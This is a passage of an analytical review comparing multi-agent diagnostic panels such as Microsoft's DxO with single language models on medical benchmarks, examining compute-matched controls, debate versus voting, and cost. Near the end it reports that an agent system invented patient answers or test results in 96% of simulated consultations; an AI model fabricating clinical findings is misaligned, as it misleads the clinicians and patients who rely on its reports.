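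SDBench suits the study of anchoring better than examination questions do because it reveals cases in stages. However, the later evidence is clearer than it would be in a hospital. The gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis when it invents test results, so those results tend to support it. Real tests can be borderline or wrong, and a system that revises its diagnosis after a clear result might not do so after an ambiguous one.

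### Five jobs for one model

The agents in most medical panels represent specialties, such as cardiology and neurology. DxO's five roles are jobs within the diagnostic process, and one language model plays all of them:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading candidates.
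- Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if confident enough, give a diagnosis. Cuarto Poder's *Desarrollan IA para diagnosticar enfermedades* describes essentially the same division of work for the version in *Science*.

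Dr. Challenger resembles the critic in Almasoud's adversarial debate, but it can propose a test as well as argue, and the gatekeeper will supply the result. Testing an objection to a correct diagnosis costs some money, but the result will usually support the diagnosis, so the panel can keep it. This isn't possible on a static case, because no further information is available.

### A finding that contradicts the leading diagnosis

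Nori and colleagues published a full transcript of DxO working through a case they ran on 26 June 2025, the day the journal released it. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Scans showed thickened soft tissue around her heart and major blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen.

The panel asked 15 questions in three rounds before ordering any test. It then ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes scar-like tissue to build up in organs, as the leading explanation. Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare overgrowth of a type of immune cell, ranked second, and lymphoma third. Dr. Challenger noted that signs of disease in the bones could move Erdheim–Chester to the top, but agreed to start with a quick, cheap blood test for the IgG4 antibody.

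The level was normal, at 62 milligrams per decilitre (reference range 4 to 86). The panel moved Erdheim–Chester disease to first place and dropped IgG4-related disease to third. It then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test. The biopsy and X-rays matched Erdheim–Chester disease.

So the panel gave up its leading diagnosis after one contrary result, a normal IgG4 level, which doesn't rule the disease out. Whether this was an overreaction depends on the probabilities the panel started with. Suppose that a third of patients with IgG4-related disease have a normal level, as do nearly all patients with the other two conditions. If the panel began at 50% for IgG4-related disease, 30% for Erdheim–Chester disease and 20% for lymphoma, correct updating gives 25%, 45% and 30%, which matches the panel's new order. If it began at 70%, 20% and 10%, IgG4-related disease should have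 stayed first. The transcript gives the ranking but not the probabilities, so the panel may have updated correctly or overreacted.

The gatekeeper invented all three results that settled the case (the antibody level, the biopsy and the X-rays). They were probably more clear-cut than a real patient's would have been.

The transcript also shows that the discussion is brief. At the two points where the panel orders tests, Dr. Test-Chooser, Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship each contribute a line or two, all within one message. It reads more like one doctor working through a checklist than a group debating. The format may still be useful, since a checklist can prompt a model to consider an alternative it would otherwise have skipped.

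### Where the 2025 gains came from

OpenAI's o3, the strongest single model in the 2025 study, diagnosed 78.6% of the 304 cases correctly when it worked alone, at an average simulated cost of $7,850. DxO running on o3 came in several versions:

| Version | Accuracy | Average cost per case | Correct cases out of 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | 239 |
| DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 | 243 |
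| DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 249 |
| Several DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 260 |

One panel without a budget got 10 more cases right than o3 alone, a gain that was not statistically significant. Combining several panels added another 11 cases, and the total gain of 21 over o3 alone was significant.

More than half of the improvement in accuracy on o3 therefore came from ensembling. Several panels worked on the same case independently, and a final step selected the best diagnosis, so the extra 11 cases are evidence for repeated attempts, not longer discussion. A fair comparison would be with several runs of plain o3 merged in the same way, but Nori and colleagues compared the combined panels with a single run.

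The ensemble also has an advantage over a majority vote on a static case, because each panel asks its own questions and orders its own tests, so the competing diagnoses are based on partly different findings. One panel may order a biopsy that another never considers. These differences show in the combined bill, which counts a test once even if several panels order it but is still about $2,400 higher than the bill for one panel.

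A single panel's ten-case gain may owe as much to its instructions as to the discussion. The prompt for o3 alone instructed o3 to ask questions and order tests until it could reach a diagnosis, and explained the format for doing so. Unlike that prompt, DxO's instructions, which doctors helped to design, also covered ranking alternatives, looking for contrary evidence and saving money. In *MeDxAgent*, better questioning alone accounted for more than half of the gain over GPT-4o.

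The effect of DxO's prompt is difficult to separate from the effect of its panel, even in principle. One model plays every role, so a control that gave o3 all five jobs in a single prompt would be very close to DxO itself. A more informative experiment would remove one role at a time. The 2025 versions limit the panel to questions, make it answer immediately, add a budget or combine several panels, but none removes only Dr. Challenger, the role designed to counter anchoring. The study can't show whether that role contributes to DxO's accuracy.

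The more impressive result is that DxO with a budget matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. In this version, a separate call to the model estimates the price of the tests, and the panel can cancel an order after seeing the estimate. But o3 alone had no instruction to economise, so some of the saving probably comes from simply telling the model that tests cost money. These costs cover visits and tests. Computing for DxO on o3 cost about 15 cents a case, so the team had little reason to match the two systems' computing budgets.

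Across models from six developers, DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and the weaker models gained the most. With a single panel and no budget limit, the gain was statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. Nori and colleagues suggest that the explicit ranking and test selection give weaker models a structure for medical reasoning that they can't supply themselves.

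### GPT-5 with and without the panel

The paper in *Science* repeats the experiment with newer models. DxO running on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly. According to Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026), GPT-5 alone, with a simple prompt, scored 78.9% at about $8,400 a case. The panel scored a little over four points higher and cost about $3,000 less per case.

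Four percentage points on 304 cases is a margin of 13 patients, but the two accuracy totals don't show how many of GPT-5's diagnoses the panel corrected and how many it made wrong. If it corrected 15 and made two wrong, the gain is almost certainly real. If it corrected 37 and made 24 wrong, the gain could easily be luck, and a hospital would want to know about the 24 new errors.

The paper also tested DxO on 325 emergency admissions, where it scored 80.3%. GPT-5 alone did about as well, at about the same cost.

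Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On the journal cases, DxO raised GPT-5.5's score from 72% to almost 87% at a slightly lower cost. On the emergency cases, the model scored about 85% with or without the panel. The table compares these results with the 2025 figures for a single panel on o3.

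| Cases | Model | Alone | With DxO | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 42% |
| Journal | GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 53% |
| Journal | o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 15% |
| Journal | GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 20% |
| Emergency | GPT-5 | about 80% | 80.3% | close to none |
| Emergency | GPT-5.5 | about 85% | about 85% | none |

The GPT-5.5 result complicates the view that panels help less as models improve. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5, yet the panel raised its score on the journal cases by more than three times as many points. Oddly, without the panel, GPT-5.5 scored about seven points lower than GPT-5 on those cases but about five points higher on emergency admissions.

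One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 stops investigating sooner when its prompt doesn't tell it how thorough to be. In the 2025 study, models that spent more on tests were generally more accurate, so a newer model that requests less testing could score lower on cases that depend on an unusual test. If so, adding a sentence or two to the simple prompt might recover much of the 15 points. The panel's score would still be high, but a cheaper method could have achieved most of it.

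Microsoft's researchers said that gains in accuracy naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical maximum, and a spokesperson added that DxO is meant to lower costs as well as improve accuracy. That maximum can't explain why the panel left GPT-5 at about 80% on the emergency cases, because GPT-5.5 alone reached 85% on the same set.

The journal chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and in many of them the obvious explanation is wrong. This favours DxO, because a panel that keeps looking for evidence against its leading diagnosis should do well on such cases, for the same reason that Ke and colleagues' devil's advocate did well on published misdiagnoses. The obvious explanation is presumably right more often among emergency admissions, so the extra scrutiny has less to correct. This is only the likeliest explanation of the result, because the two sets may differ in other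 ways, such as how much the diagnosis depends on a test that few people would think to order.

For low-end models, the choice of model also matters more than the panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, gained about 22 points from DxO but still finished about ten points behind GPT-5 working alone.

### Scurvy and hand sanitiser

The developers illustrate the panel's advantage with cases in which the single model pursued the wrong explanation. The example in the *Science* paper is a patient with scurvy, a vitamin C deficiency that is now rare in wealthy countries. Scurvy can cause leg pain and weakness, so doctors sometimes mistake it for a nerve or muscle disease. GPT-5 alone pursued a neurological explanation. The panel asked about the patient's diet and past surgery, both relevant because a deficiency can result from eating too little of a nutrient or from gut surgery that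 reduces absorption.

As a rough illustration, suppose the initial probability of scurvy is only 2%, and that 95% of patients with scurvy report a very poor diet, compared with 5% of similar patients without it. If the patient reports a very poor diet, the probability of scurvy rises to about 28%, enough to justify a vitamin C test that could settle the matter. Asking about diet adds nothing to the bill if it happens during a visit already under way.

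In a staged case, a diagnostician learns about a patient's diet only if it asks. The error may therefore begin with the choice of questions, before anchoring in the strict sense. An agent whose first impression is neurological may ask only neurological questions, collect findings that seem to confirm that impression, and see nothing that contradicts it. The drop in *MeDxAgent*'s accuracy when early guesses guided its questions fits this pattern.

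The 2025 study describes a similar example in more detail. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser and become intoxicated. Working alone, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431 and gave a wrong diagnosis. In DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing suggested exposure to a toxin inside the hospital. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the total bill was $795.

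In the published account, Dr. Hypothesis contributed the useful idea, and the panel considered the right explanation from the beginning. It didn't have to abandon a wrong diagnosis, and no argument between the roles changed its conclusion. The example is good evidence that listing alternatives early can save money and lead to the right answer, but weaker evidence on whether the roles correct one another.

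Nori and colleagues also read a variety of cases in which DxO and o3 disagreed. They report that DxO often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression. They credit the difference to Dr. Hypothesis's running list of diagnoses and Dr. Challenger's objections. This account is plausible, but they don't report how often this happened. A stricter test would have o3 write down a ranked list of diagnoses after every finding, as DxO does, and compare how much each system's list changed.

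### The comparison with doctors

For the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors questioned the same gatekeeper through a chat window and got 19.9% of their diagnoses right, at an average cost of $2,963 and in just under 12 minutes a case. The most accurate doctor reached 41%.

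The doctors couldn't look anything up, because the published cases and their answers are online. Doctors do look things up in practice, and the paper in *Science* added a condition that allowed it. Their accuracy was 22.3% without reference tools and 36.1% with them. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, describes the tools as textbooks and internet searches. The 13.8-point gain was about three times what GPT-5 gained from the panel. On the emergency admissions, doctors scored 46.8%.

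On the journal cases, DxO leads the better-equipped doctors by 47 points, and GPT-5 alone leads them by 43. The single model therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the panel's lead on those cases, and for nearly all of it on the emergency cases. The comparison with doctors is a strong result for language models, but it provides little evidence that a panel improves on a single model.

The comparison with doctors is also less direct than it looks, since the doctors worked on only the 56 most recent journal cases while the main figures for DxO cover all 304. This difference probably doesn't make DxO look better than it should, because in 2025 the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. DxO running on o3 got 47 of the 56 right, or 83.9%, whether it could order several things at once or, like the doctors, only one at a time.

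The team kept these 56 cases hidden during development, and most were published after the training data for the 2025 models ended. The protection against memorisation is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out after the journal had published every case. But without the panel, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5, which would be odd if it had memorised the answers.

A more serious problem is that the doctors were family doctors and hospital generalists, who usually refer cases like these to a specialist or a team. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether an AI system should be measured against one doctor or a hospital team. The team seems the natural comparison for a system designed to imitate a group of doctors discussing a patient. A group of specialists who could question the gatekeeper and confer among themselves would do better than 36%, though nobody knows by how much.

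None of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study couldn't measure how often DxO finds a disease in someone who has none. A role like Dr. Challenger could do harm in patients without serious illness. If someone has an ordinary tension headache, a search for evidence against the obvious diagnosis can lead to scans, incidental findings and further tests. Dr. Stewardship is meant to limit this, but the study can't show whether it succeeds in these patients.

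The simulation also doesn't show whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft plans to study DxO in emergency and urgent care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their normal treatment, and those who agree will also talk to DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health work, expects it to be the largest study of its kind. If the researchers also gave each patient's answers and test results to GPT-5.5 alone, they could see how often the panel and the single model disagree on real patients, and which is right.

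## Panels against single models given the same computing budget

Microsoft's team compared several merged DxO panels with one run of o3, so the panels had more attempts at every case. Most comparisons between panels and single models have a similar flaw. A panel makes more calls to the model, writes more text, often works from longer and more careful prompts, and usually ends with an extra call that chooses or rewrites the answer. Each of these differences can raise the score even if no agent gets useful information from another.

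Panels can use far more computing than a single model giving one short answer. In a study by Bokov and colleagues, panels used about 107,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per case for free-form reports and 133,000 for reports in a fixed format. If such a panel is more accurate than one short answer, some or all of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the exchange of views.

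### Four controls

Four kinds of rival can separate the causes:

- One agent gets a much larger allowance of text and an instruction to work carefully. This tests whether the panel only gains from longer reasoning.
- The same model answers as many times as the panel calls it, and the most common answer wins. This tests whether the gain comes from extra attempts.
- Agents with specialist roles answer without reading one another, and a vote or a chair combines their opinions. This tests whether the roles and the final step are enough without discussion.
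- Agents discuss the case without roles. Comparing them with the full panel shows what the roles add.

"The same budget" can mean the same number of calls, the same amount of text written, the same total of text read and written, or the same running time. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models on general questions, compared a debate of three agents over three rounds with a majority vote over nine separate answers. Both methods wrote about the same amount, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because its agents reread the growing transcript in every round.

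That rereading also leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models this as a budget of W tokens per agent, of which the question takes q and fixed overhead takes c. An agent working alone has W − q − c left for reasoning. In a debate among n agents whose messages are m tokens long, each agent must also read (n − 1)m tokens from the others. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a 1,400-token case and four other agents writing 600 tokens each, an agent has 6,600 tokens for reasoning if it works alone and 4,200 if it debates, ignoring fixed overhead. If more reasoning never lowers accuracy, a vote among agents working alone does at least as well as the debate.

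The result reverses only if colleagues' messages raise the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited reasoning, and by enough to make up for the computing used to read them. A colleague that had seen a different test result or found a relevant guideline could raise it. But the members of a medical panel usually share one file, so a colleague can help in this way only by supplying an idea that the agent would not have reached however long it reasoned.

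### Results on general questions

Researchers have applied these controls most carefully outside medicine. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on MMLU (a large exam covering many academic subjects) and 5.7 on common-sense questions. It had no advantage over the vote of nine.

The agents did correct one another, changing answers from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Teams of differing agents overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. But voting raised accuracy by at least as much, so even many real corrections don't show that a panel was worth the computation it used.

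*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) adds the long-answer control and another control in which agents revise their own answers without seeing one another's. The table shows percentage accuracy on a hard subset of MMLU.

| Model | One short answer | One long, careful answer | Agents revising alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Ministral | 53.7 | 70.0 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
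| Llama | 46.0 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

The long answer beat the debate for all three models and used 600 to 1,500 tokens, compared with 17,000 to 29,000 for the debate. Part of its gain may come from its prompt, which told the model to try several approaches and check them. The long answer was less successful on hard mathematics, where Qwen scored 43.5% with it and 58.8% with debate. Agents revising alone reached 61.0%.

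Some results favour debate. In an experiment in *PACE* (2026) on 1,000 ten-option exam questions, debate beat a majority vote by 1.3 points (13 questions) on a comparable computing budget. A method in which later models read and combine earlier models' answers beat the vote by 2.7 points (27 questions). *PACE* also re-analysed another set of results, in which multi-agent systems beat a single step-by-step answer in 42% of comparisons and a vote over five samples in 25%.

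Small average differences can also hide large changes on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many wins and losses cancelled out. In a clinic, each loss would be a patient whom voting would have diagnosed correctly with less computation, and a correct diagnosis for someone else would not make up for it.

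### Why debate can leave the average unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for these results. Their model works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

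Suppose five agents each have an urn of ten balls, seven of them the colour of the correct answer, so each agent is right 70% of the time. After one round, each agent adds one ball for each of the five answers. On average 3.5 of those are correct, so an urn then holds 10.5 correct balls out of 15 on average, which is still 70%. The share rises to 80% if all five agents are right and falls to 60% if only two are, but the average across discussions does not change.

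Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever the other agents are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. This means that the belief's expected next value equals its current value.

The theorem is about the average agent, while a panel returns one answer, usually by a vote. In the example, a vote taken before any discussion is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 82.6% if the agents draw again after one round of discussion and then vote. Discussion makes the agents more alike without making them more accurate, so voting improves accuracy slightly less.

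Choi and colleagues tested this on seven sets of questions, including the 272 professional-medicine questions in MMLU, using five agents and two to five rounds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the group's final answer, as a range over the numbers of rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 78.7 | 74.4 | 78.9 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 79.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
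| Debate, all agents read one another | 80.5 | 74.6–78.7 | 83.8–84.2 |
| Debate, each agent reads only some others | 80.5–81.6 | 78.3–80.1 | 83.5–83.8 |
| Debate through a central agent | 81.3–81.6 | 58.5–69.5 | 79.8–80.5 |

The results on medicine are less one-sided than the paper's headline finding. With Qwen, every form of debate beat the vote, by three to six questions out of 272. When the agents had roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, the two forms in which they directly read one another's responses beat the vote by three to five questions. Choi and colleagues suggest that varied roles may help here. With Llama, the vote won every time. Differences of five questions could easily be due to chance, and both models are small and now old.

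The Llama figures also depart from the theory. With discussion through a central agent, the group's accuracy fell from 69.5% after two rounds to 58.5% after five, far below that of one agent working alone. Growing agreement can remove the benefit of voting, but it can't easily make a group that much less accurate than its own members. The central agent was probably replacing correct answers with wrong ones, which would make accuracy drift downward instead of following a martingale.

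Choi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy agents lose by abandoning correct answers. They made Qwen's agents keep any correct answer for the rest of the debate, which raised accuracy on the medical questions to between 89% and 90%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answers. A practical version, in which agents keep answers that match the majority, improved accuracy on arithmetic but left it at about 80% on the medical questions.

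### How well the model fits a medical case

The theorem depends on conditions that a diagnostic panel may not meet. Agents in the urn model count answers and ignore arguments. A colleague might point out that the patient's sodium level rules out the leading diagnosis, and that should carry more weight than a vote without a reason. If sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, average accuracy will rise with discussion. Accuracy can also fall, as it did in Almasoud's adversarial debates, where the judge accepted plausible objections to correct diagnoses.

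The theorem also requires colleagues to be as reliable as the agent reading them. A panel in which one model plays every specialist comes close to meeting this condition. A panel whose cardiologist knew more about hearts would not meet it, and the weaker members could gain from reading the cardiologist's contributions. Even then, Choi and colleagues show that a group-wide measure of belief stays level in their model, because the agents in it have no way to tell whom to trust.

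A third condition is a fixed list of answers. An urn with no red balls will never produce one, so agents in the model can't arrive at a diagnosis that none of them had considered, although doctors in discussion sometimes do. The researchers tried one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and scores barely changed from round to round. That is reassuring for the theory, but summarising news is very different from naming a rare disease.

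Finally, the theorem covers only the pooling of existing opinions and assumes that no new information arrives between rounds. It can't be used to predict how well a panel will respond to a test result that arrives partway through a staged case.

### Exams, scans and hospital records

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared panels with single models and conventional systems on four kinds of medical work: answering questions about text or images, rewriting research for lay readers, predicting outcomes from health records, and analysing hospital data. The panels tested on question answering were MedAgents, MDAgents, ReConcile (in which different models discuss and then vote, with votes weighted by confidence) and ColaCare (which imitates a hospital team meeting). On the text questions, all the panels except ReConcile used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for their agents, and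 it also served as the single model.

On 200 MedQA exam questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.5% with a plain prompt and 87.3% when told to reason step by step. A majority vote over several step-by-step answers scored 89.9%. Among the panels, MedAgents scored 85.3%, ColaCare 84.7%, and the other two 78% to 79%. MedAgents therefore beat the plain prompt by almost eight points but did worse than a single step-by-step answer. The computing budgets were not equal, but the single step-by-step answer outscored every panel with one model call, while each panel used many.

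On multiple-choice questions about research abstracts, the best panel and the best single-model method scored within a point of each other. On free-text answers, which another language model graded, a plain prompt scored 91.2 and the panels scored between 62.5 and 81.7. This is evidence against the idea that discussion helps most on open-ended questions, although the questions were about papers, not patients.

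Specialised models were the most accurate on images and records. On pathology images, a conventional model trained on similar questions scored 91.4%, compared with 75.9% for MedAgents and 74.5% for the best single-model method. On one set of radiology questions, MedAgents had its clearest advantage over the single model, at 7.6 points, but trailed the best specialised model by 12.

For hospital records, Zhu, He and colleagues measured how often a system gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 50. On deaths in intensive-care records, ColaCare, a panel made from DeepSeek-V3, scored 82.9, while DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9. GPT-4o alone scored 86.0, and a model built for such data scored 94.3. The benchmark includes no majority vote for this task, so the panel's six-point gain over DeepSeek-V3 could come from repeated attempts rather than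 discussion.

Panels did best at data analysis, which involved extracting data, fitting a predictive model, drawing charts and writing a report. On 12 modelling tasks using records from a hospital in Wuhan, the single model got one right and produced no usable result for six. OpenManus, an open-source agent system, got five right and produced no usable result for one.

The agent systems could also run the code they wrote, whereas the single model only generated code from a description of the data. The ability to run a program, see an error and fix it would explain much of the difference. A fair control would be one agent with the same tools. Completing an analysis is also a different skill from reaching a diagnosis by discussion, so this result gives little support to specialist panels.

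### Consulting only on doubtful cases

Some results do favour discussion over voting. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfAgents*, timed GPT-4o on MedQA questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.6% | 2.1 seconds |
| Majority vote | 51.2% | 10.6 seconds |
| MedAgents | 58.8% | 113.4 seconds |
| ColaCare | 60.8% | 98.3 seconds |

ColaCare beat the vote by almost ten points, but the vote used only three samples, and GPT-4o could have produced nearly 30 in the time ColaCare took. The single model's prompt was also weak. In a second experiment with GPT-4o on MedQA, whose scores differed from the first, a single answer was correct 56.8% of the time and ColaCare 79.9%. With two worked examples added to its prompt, the single model took about a second per answer and reached 72.4%, which closed two-thirds of the gap without any discussion.

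With DeepSeek-V3, the vote beat three of the four panels on MedQA. On two other sets of exam questions, MedAgents beat the vote by 9 and 15 points. These are among the largest medical gains for discussion over voting, and the choice of questions may have helped. Zhao and colleagues followed the sampling approach of a benchmark called MedAgentsBench and focused on difficult questions. That benchmark's hard set keeps only questions that fewer than half of a group of models answered correctly. On such questions a model's most common answer is often wrong, and voting reinforces it. A panel gains from anything that moves it to a different answer, much as Ke and colleagues' devil's advocate gained from cases that doctors had misdiagnosed.

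ConfAgents, the researchers' own system, calls in more agents only when the first answer looks uncertain. Its rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's probabilities into a set of answers that will contain the correct one at a chosen rate. It works as follows:

1. A main agent assigns a probability to each answer option.
2. The system finds similar questions whose answers are known and checks what probability the agent gave to the correct option in each.
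3. It sets a cut-off low enough to have kept the correct option in about 95% of those questions.
4. Every option on the new question that clears the cut-off goes into a set. If the set has one member, the agent gives that answer. If it has more, the system calls in specialists.

With 19 similar questions, the rule's threshold is the lowest probability that the agent gave to the correct answer on any of them. Suppose that was 12%. If the agent gives the four options of a new question probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, it answers alone. If it gives them 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it gets help, because two options are above 12%.

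The 95% guarantee strictly holds only when the known questions and the new one are interchangeable draws from the same source. Choosing the most similar questions afresh each time breaks that condition, so 95% is better read as a target. The rule also misses confident mistakes, because an agent that assigns 95% probability to a wrong diagnosis will usually answer alone.

The specialists in ConfAgents do not debate. Each takes one possible diagnosis, breaks it into smaller questions, searches the Merck Manual (a standard medical reference) and writes a report. The main agent then decides. On MedQA with DeepSeek-V3, the full system, which consults specialists on only some questions, scored 75.7% and took 66 seconds per question. Consulting them on every question scored 76.5% and took 193 seconds, so selective consultation took about two-thirds less time and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage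 points.

When the specialists could search only once instead of repeatedly, accuracy fell to 65.5%, about the same as the model answering alone with a plain prompt (65.7%). Nearly all of the system's advantage therefore came from looking things up, which fits the token-budget argument, since text from the manual can add to what an agent knows in a way that another agent trained on the same data mostly can't.

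### Specialists who never confer

Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, tested the third kind of control, a panel with roles and a chair but no discussion. In their system, CAMP, an attending-physician agent picks three specialists for the patient and tells each what to concentrate on. Each specialist votes independently to keep or refuse each candidate diagnosis, or abstains if it lies outside their field. Unanimous votes usually stand. When votes conflict, the attending physician reads the specialists' reasons and decides.

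The researchers used 2,000 discharge notes from a Boston hospital and scored each method by F1, which rewards finding the right diagnoses and penalises wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-70B, CAMP scored 87.5, MedAgents 82.8 and the single model 78.7. A majority vote among several agents with identical prompts scored 85.8, beating MedAgents, the panel that discussed, with about a third of its tokens.

The order changed on a second model, Gemma-3-27B, where MedAgents scored 85.3, CAMP scored 85.1, and the majority vote scored 78.2, below the single model. On GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, CAMP scored 91.3 and the single model scored 90.0. Lu and colleagues ran no other panel on GPT-5.4.

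One of Lu and colleagues' baselines looks unsound. With Llama, a vote over ten samples used ten times as much computing as a single answer and improved on it by 0.2 points. They ran every call at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, so the ten samples were almost identical and voting could add little. A proper test would let the samples vary.

On 200 notes, increasing the panel from one specialist to three raised the score from 64.8 to 69.0, but panels of four to seven did no better than three.

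### Scoring more than the diagnosis

In their AI Consilium study, Bokov and colleagues tested whether a panel writes a better second opinion than a single model, judging more than the diagnosis. Six physicians helped set the standard by scoring panel reports on 110 cases, giving 0 to 3 points on each of eight criteria: factual accuracy, the ranking of problems, use of the data, coherence, the list of possible diagnoses, the final conclusion, the management plan and safety. The researchers then tuned a language model to score the same way and had it grade 3,040 reports, covering 190 further cases, eight models and two formats.

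The panel's final report scored higher than the main specialist's pre-discussion opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. Factual accuracy improved by 0.38 and the ranking of problems by 0.52. These gains are useful because another doctor has to act on the report.

The comparison can't show that discussion produced the gains, because one specialist's opinion takes one model call, while a panel of five specialists, the most common size in the study, needs at least 13 to produce its final report. The researchers acknowledge that they had no design matched for computation that could separate the effects of sampling, review and interaction. They record token use and attribute the gain to the whole process. Their design keeps every specialist's independent opinion, so a later study could merge those opinions in a single call and measure how much of the improvement remains.

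Other results suggest that the rounds themselves add little. Reports that every agent accepted at the first review scored 2.53 on average, compared with 2.42 for those that took two rounds and 2.44 for those that took three or more, although the cases were equally complex. The lower scores don't mean that discussion harmed the longer cases. Roughly half of the gap arises because GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model in the study with an overall score of 2.74, wrote about a quarter of the one-round reports. But if further rounds improved reports much, some sign of it should appear in the scores.

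The agents unanimously accepted the shared report at the first review in 40% of runs, by the second in 85%, and eventually in 98%. Of the agents that objected in the first round, 83% accepted the revised report in the second, while only 7% of those that had accepted the first version then objected. With one model, Qwen3.5-27B, every specialist objected to every first draft, yet almost every panel still ended in agreement. This pattern seems to reflect a tendency of the model more than a response to the patients' cases.

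GPT-5.6-Sol's mark for the final conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis, fell from 1.88 before the panel discussion to between 1.69 and 1.77 afterwards. The strongest model may therefore have lost a little diagnostic accuracy in discussion, while its reports became safer and better organised. But this is the study's weakest measurement. The grading model's marks for final conclusions differed from the physicians' by 1.67 on average, whereas a grader that gave every report 1.5 could never be wrong by more than 1.5. The error figure includes a penalty, probably for verdicts with no score, which may explain part of the large error.

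Bokov and colleagues cite a large comparison, *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that agent systems bring moderate gains with more than ten times the tokens and twice the delay. That study mainly tests OpenManus, a general system that plans, searches the web and runs code, but has no specialists debating a diagnosis.

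In simulated consultations on 214 cases, where a patient answers questions in turn, the underlying Llama-4 model was right in 51.4%. OpenManus scored 48.1% without medical instructions and 60.3% with a medical prompt and encouragement to use its tools, using 169,000 tokens per case instead of 14,600. The nine-point gain over Llama-4 was not statistically significant. On hard exam questions, OpenManus made a statistically significant gain of seven points with about a hundred times the tokens. Liu and colleagues also found that the best-scoring version invented a patient's answer or a test result in 96% of the consultations, though a filter caught most of these.

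The study is good evidence that extra computation yields little improvement in some agent systems. It didn't compare these systems with a single model that used the same number of tokens to answer repeatedly, so it doesn't show whether even the modest gains required an agent system.

### Open-ended and staged cases

Defenders of panels can fairly object that most of the matched comparisons use multiple-choice questions. Because the possible answers are already listed, voting only means picking the most common letter. In real diagnosis, someone has to think of the disease first, and then decide which question or test would confirm it.

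*AgentClinic*, the simulated clinic that Liu and colleagues used, turns MedQA exam questions into consultations in which the model must gather the facts itself. Accuracy can then fall to less than a tenth of its level on the original questions. Results from the exam version may therefore be a poor guide to which method does best in the clinic version.

Discussion can also help more when the diagnosis is open-ended. Separate samples may scatter across many diseases, so that the correct one appears only once and loses the vote. In a discussion, another panel member can check that suggestion against the file and see that it explains a finding the others ignored. The best evidence is Chen and colleagues' panel, which beat a majority vote on 302 rare-disease cases. However, that panel used GPT-4, and Almasoud found almost no benefit from combining opinions on the same cases with GPT-5.1.

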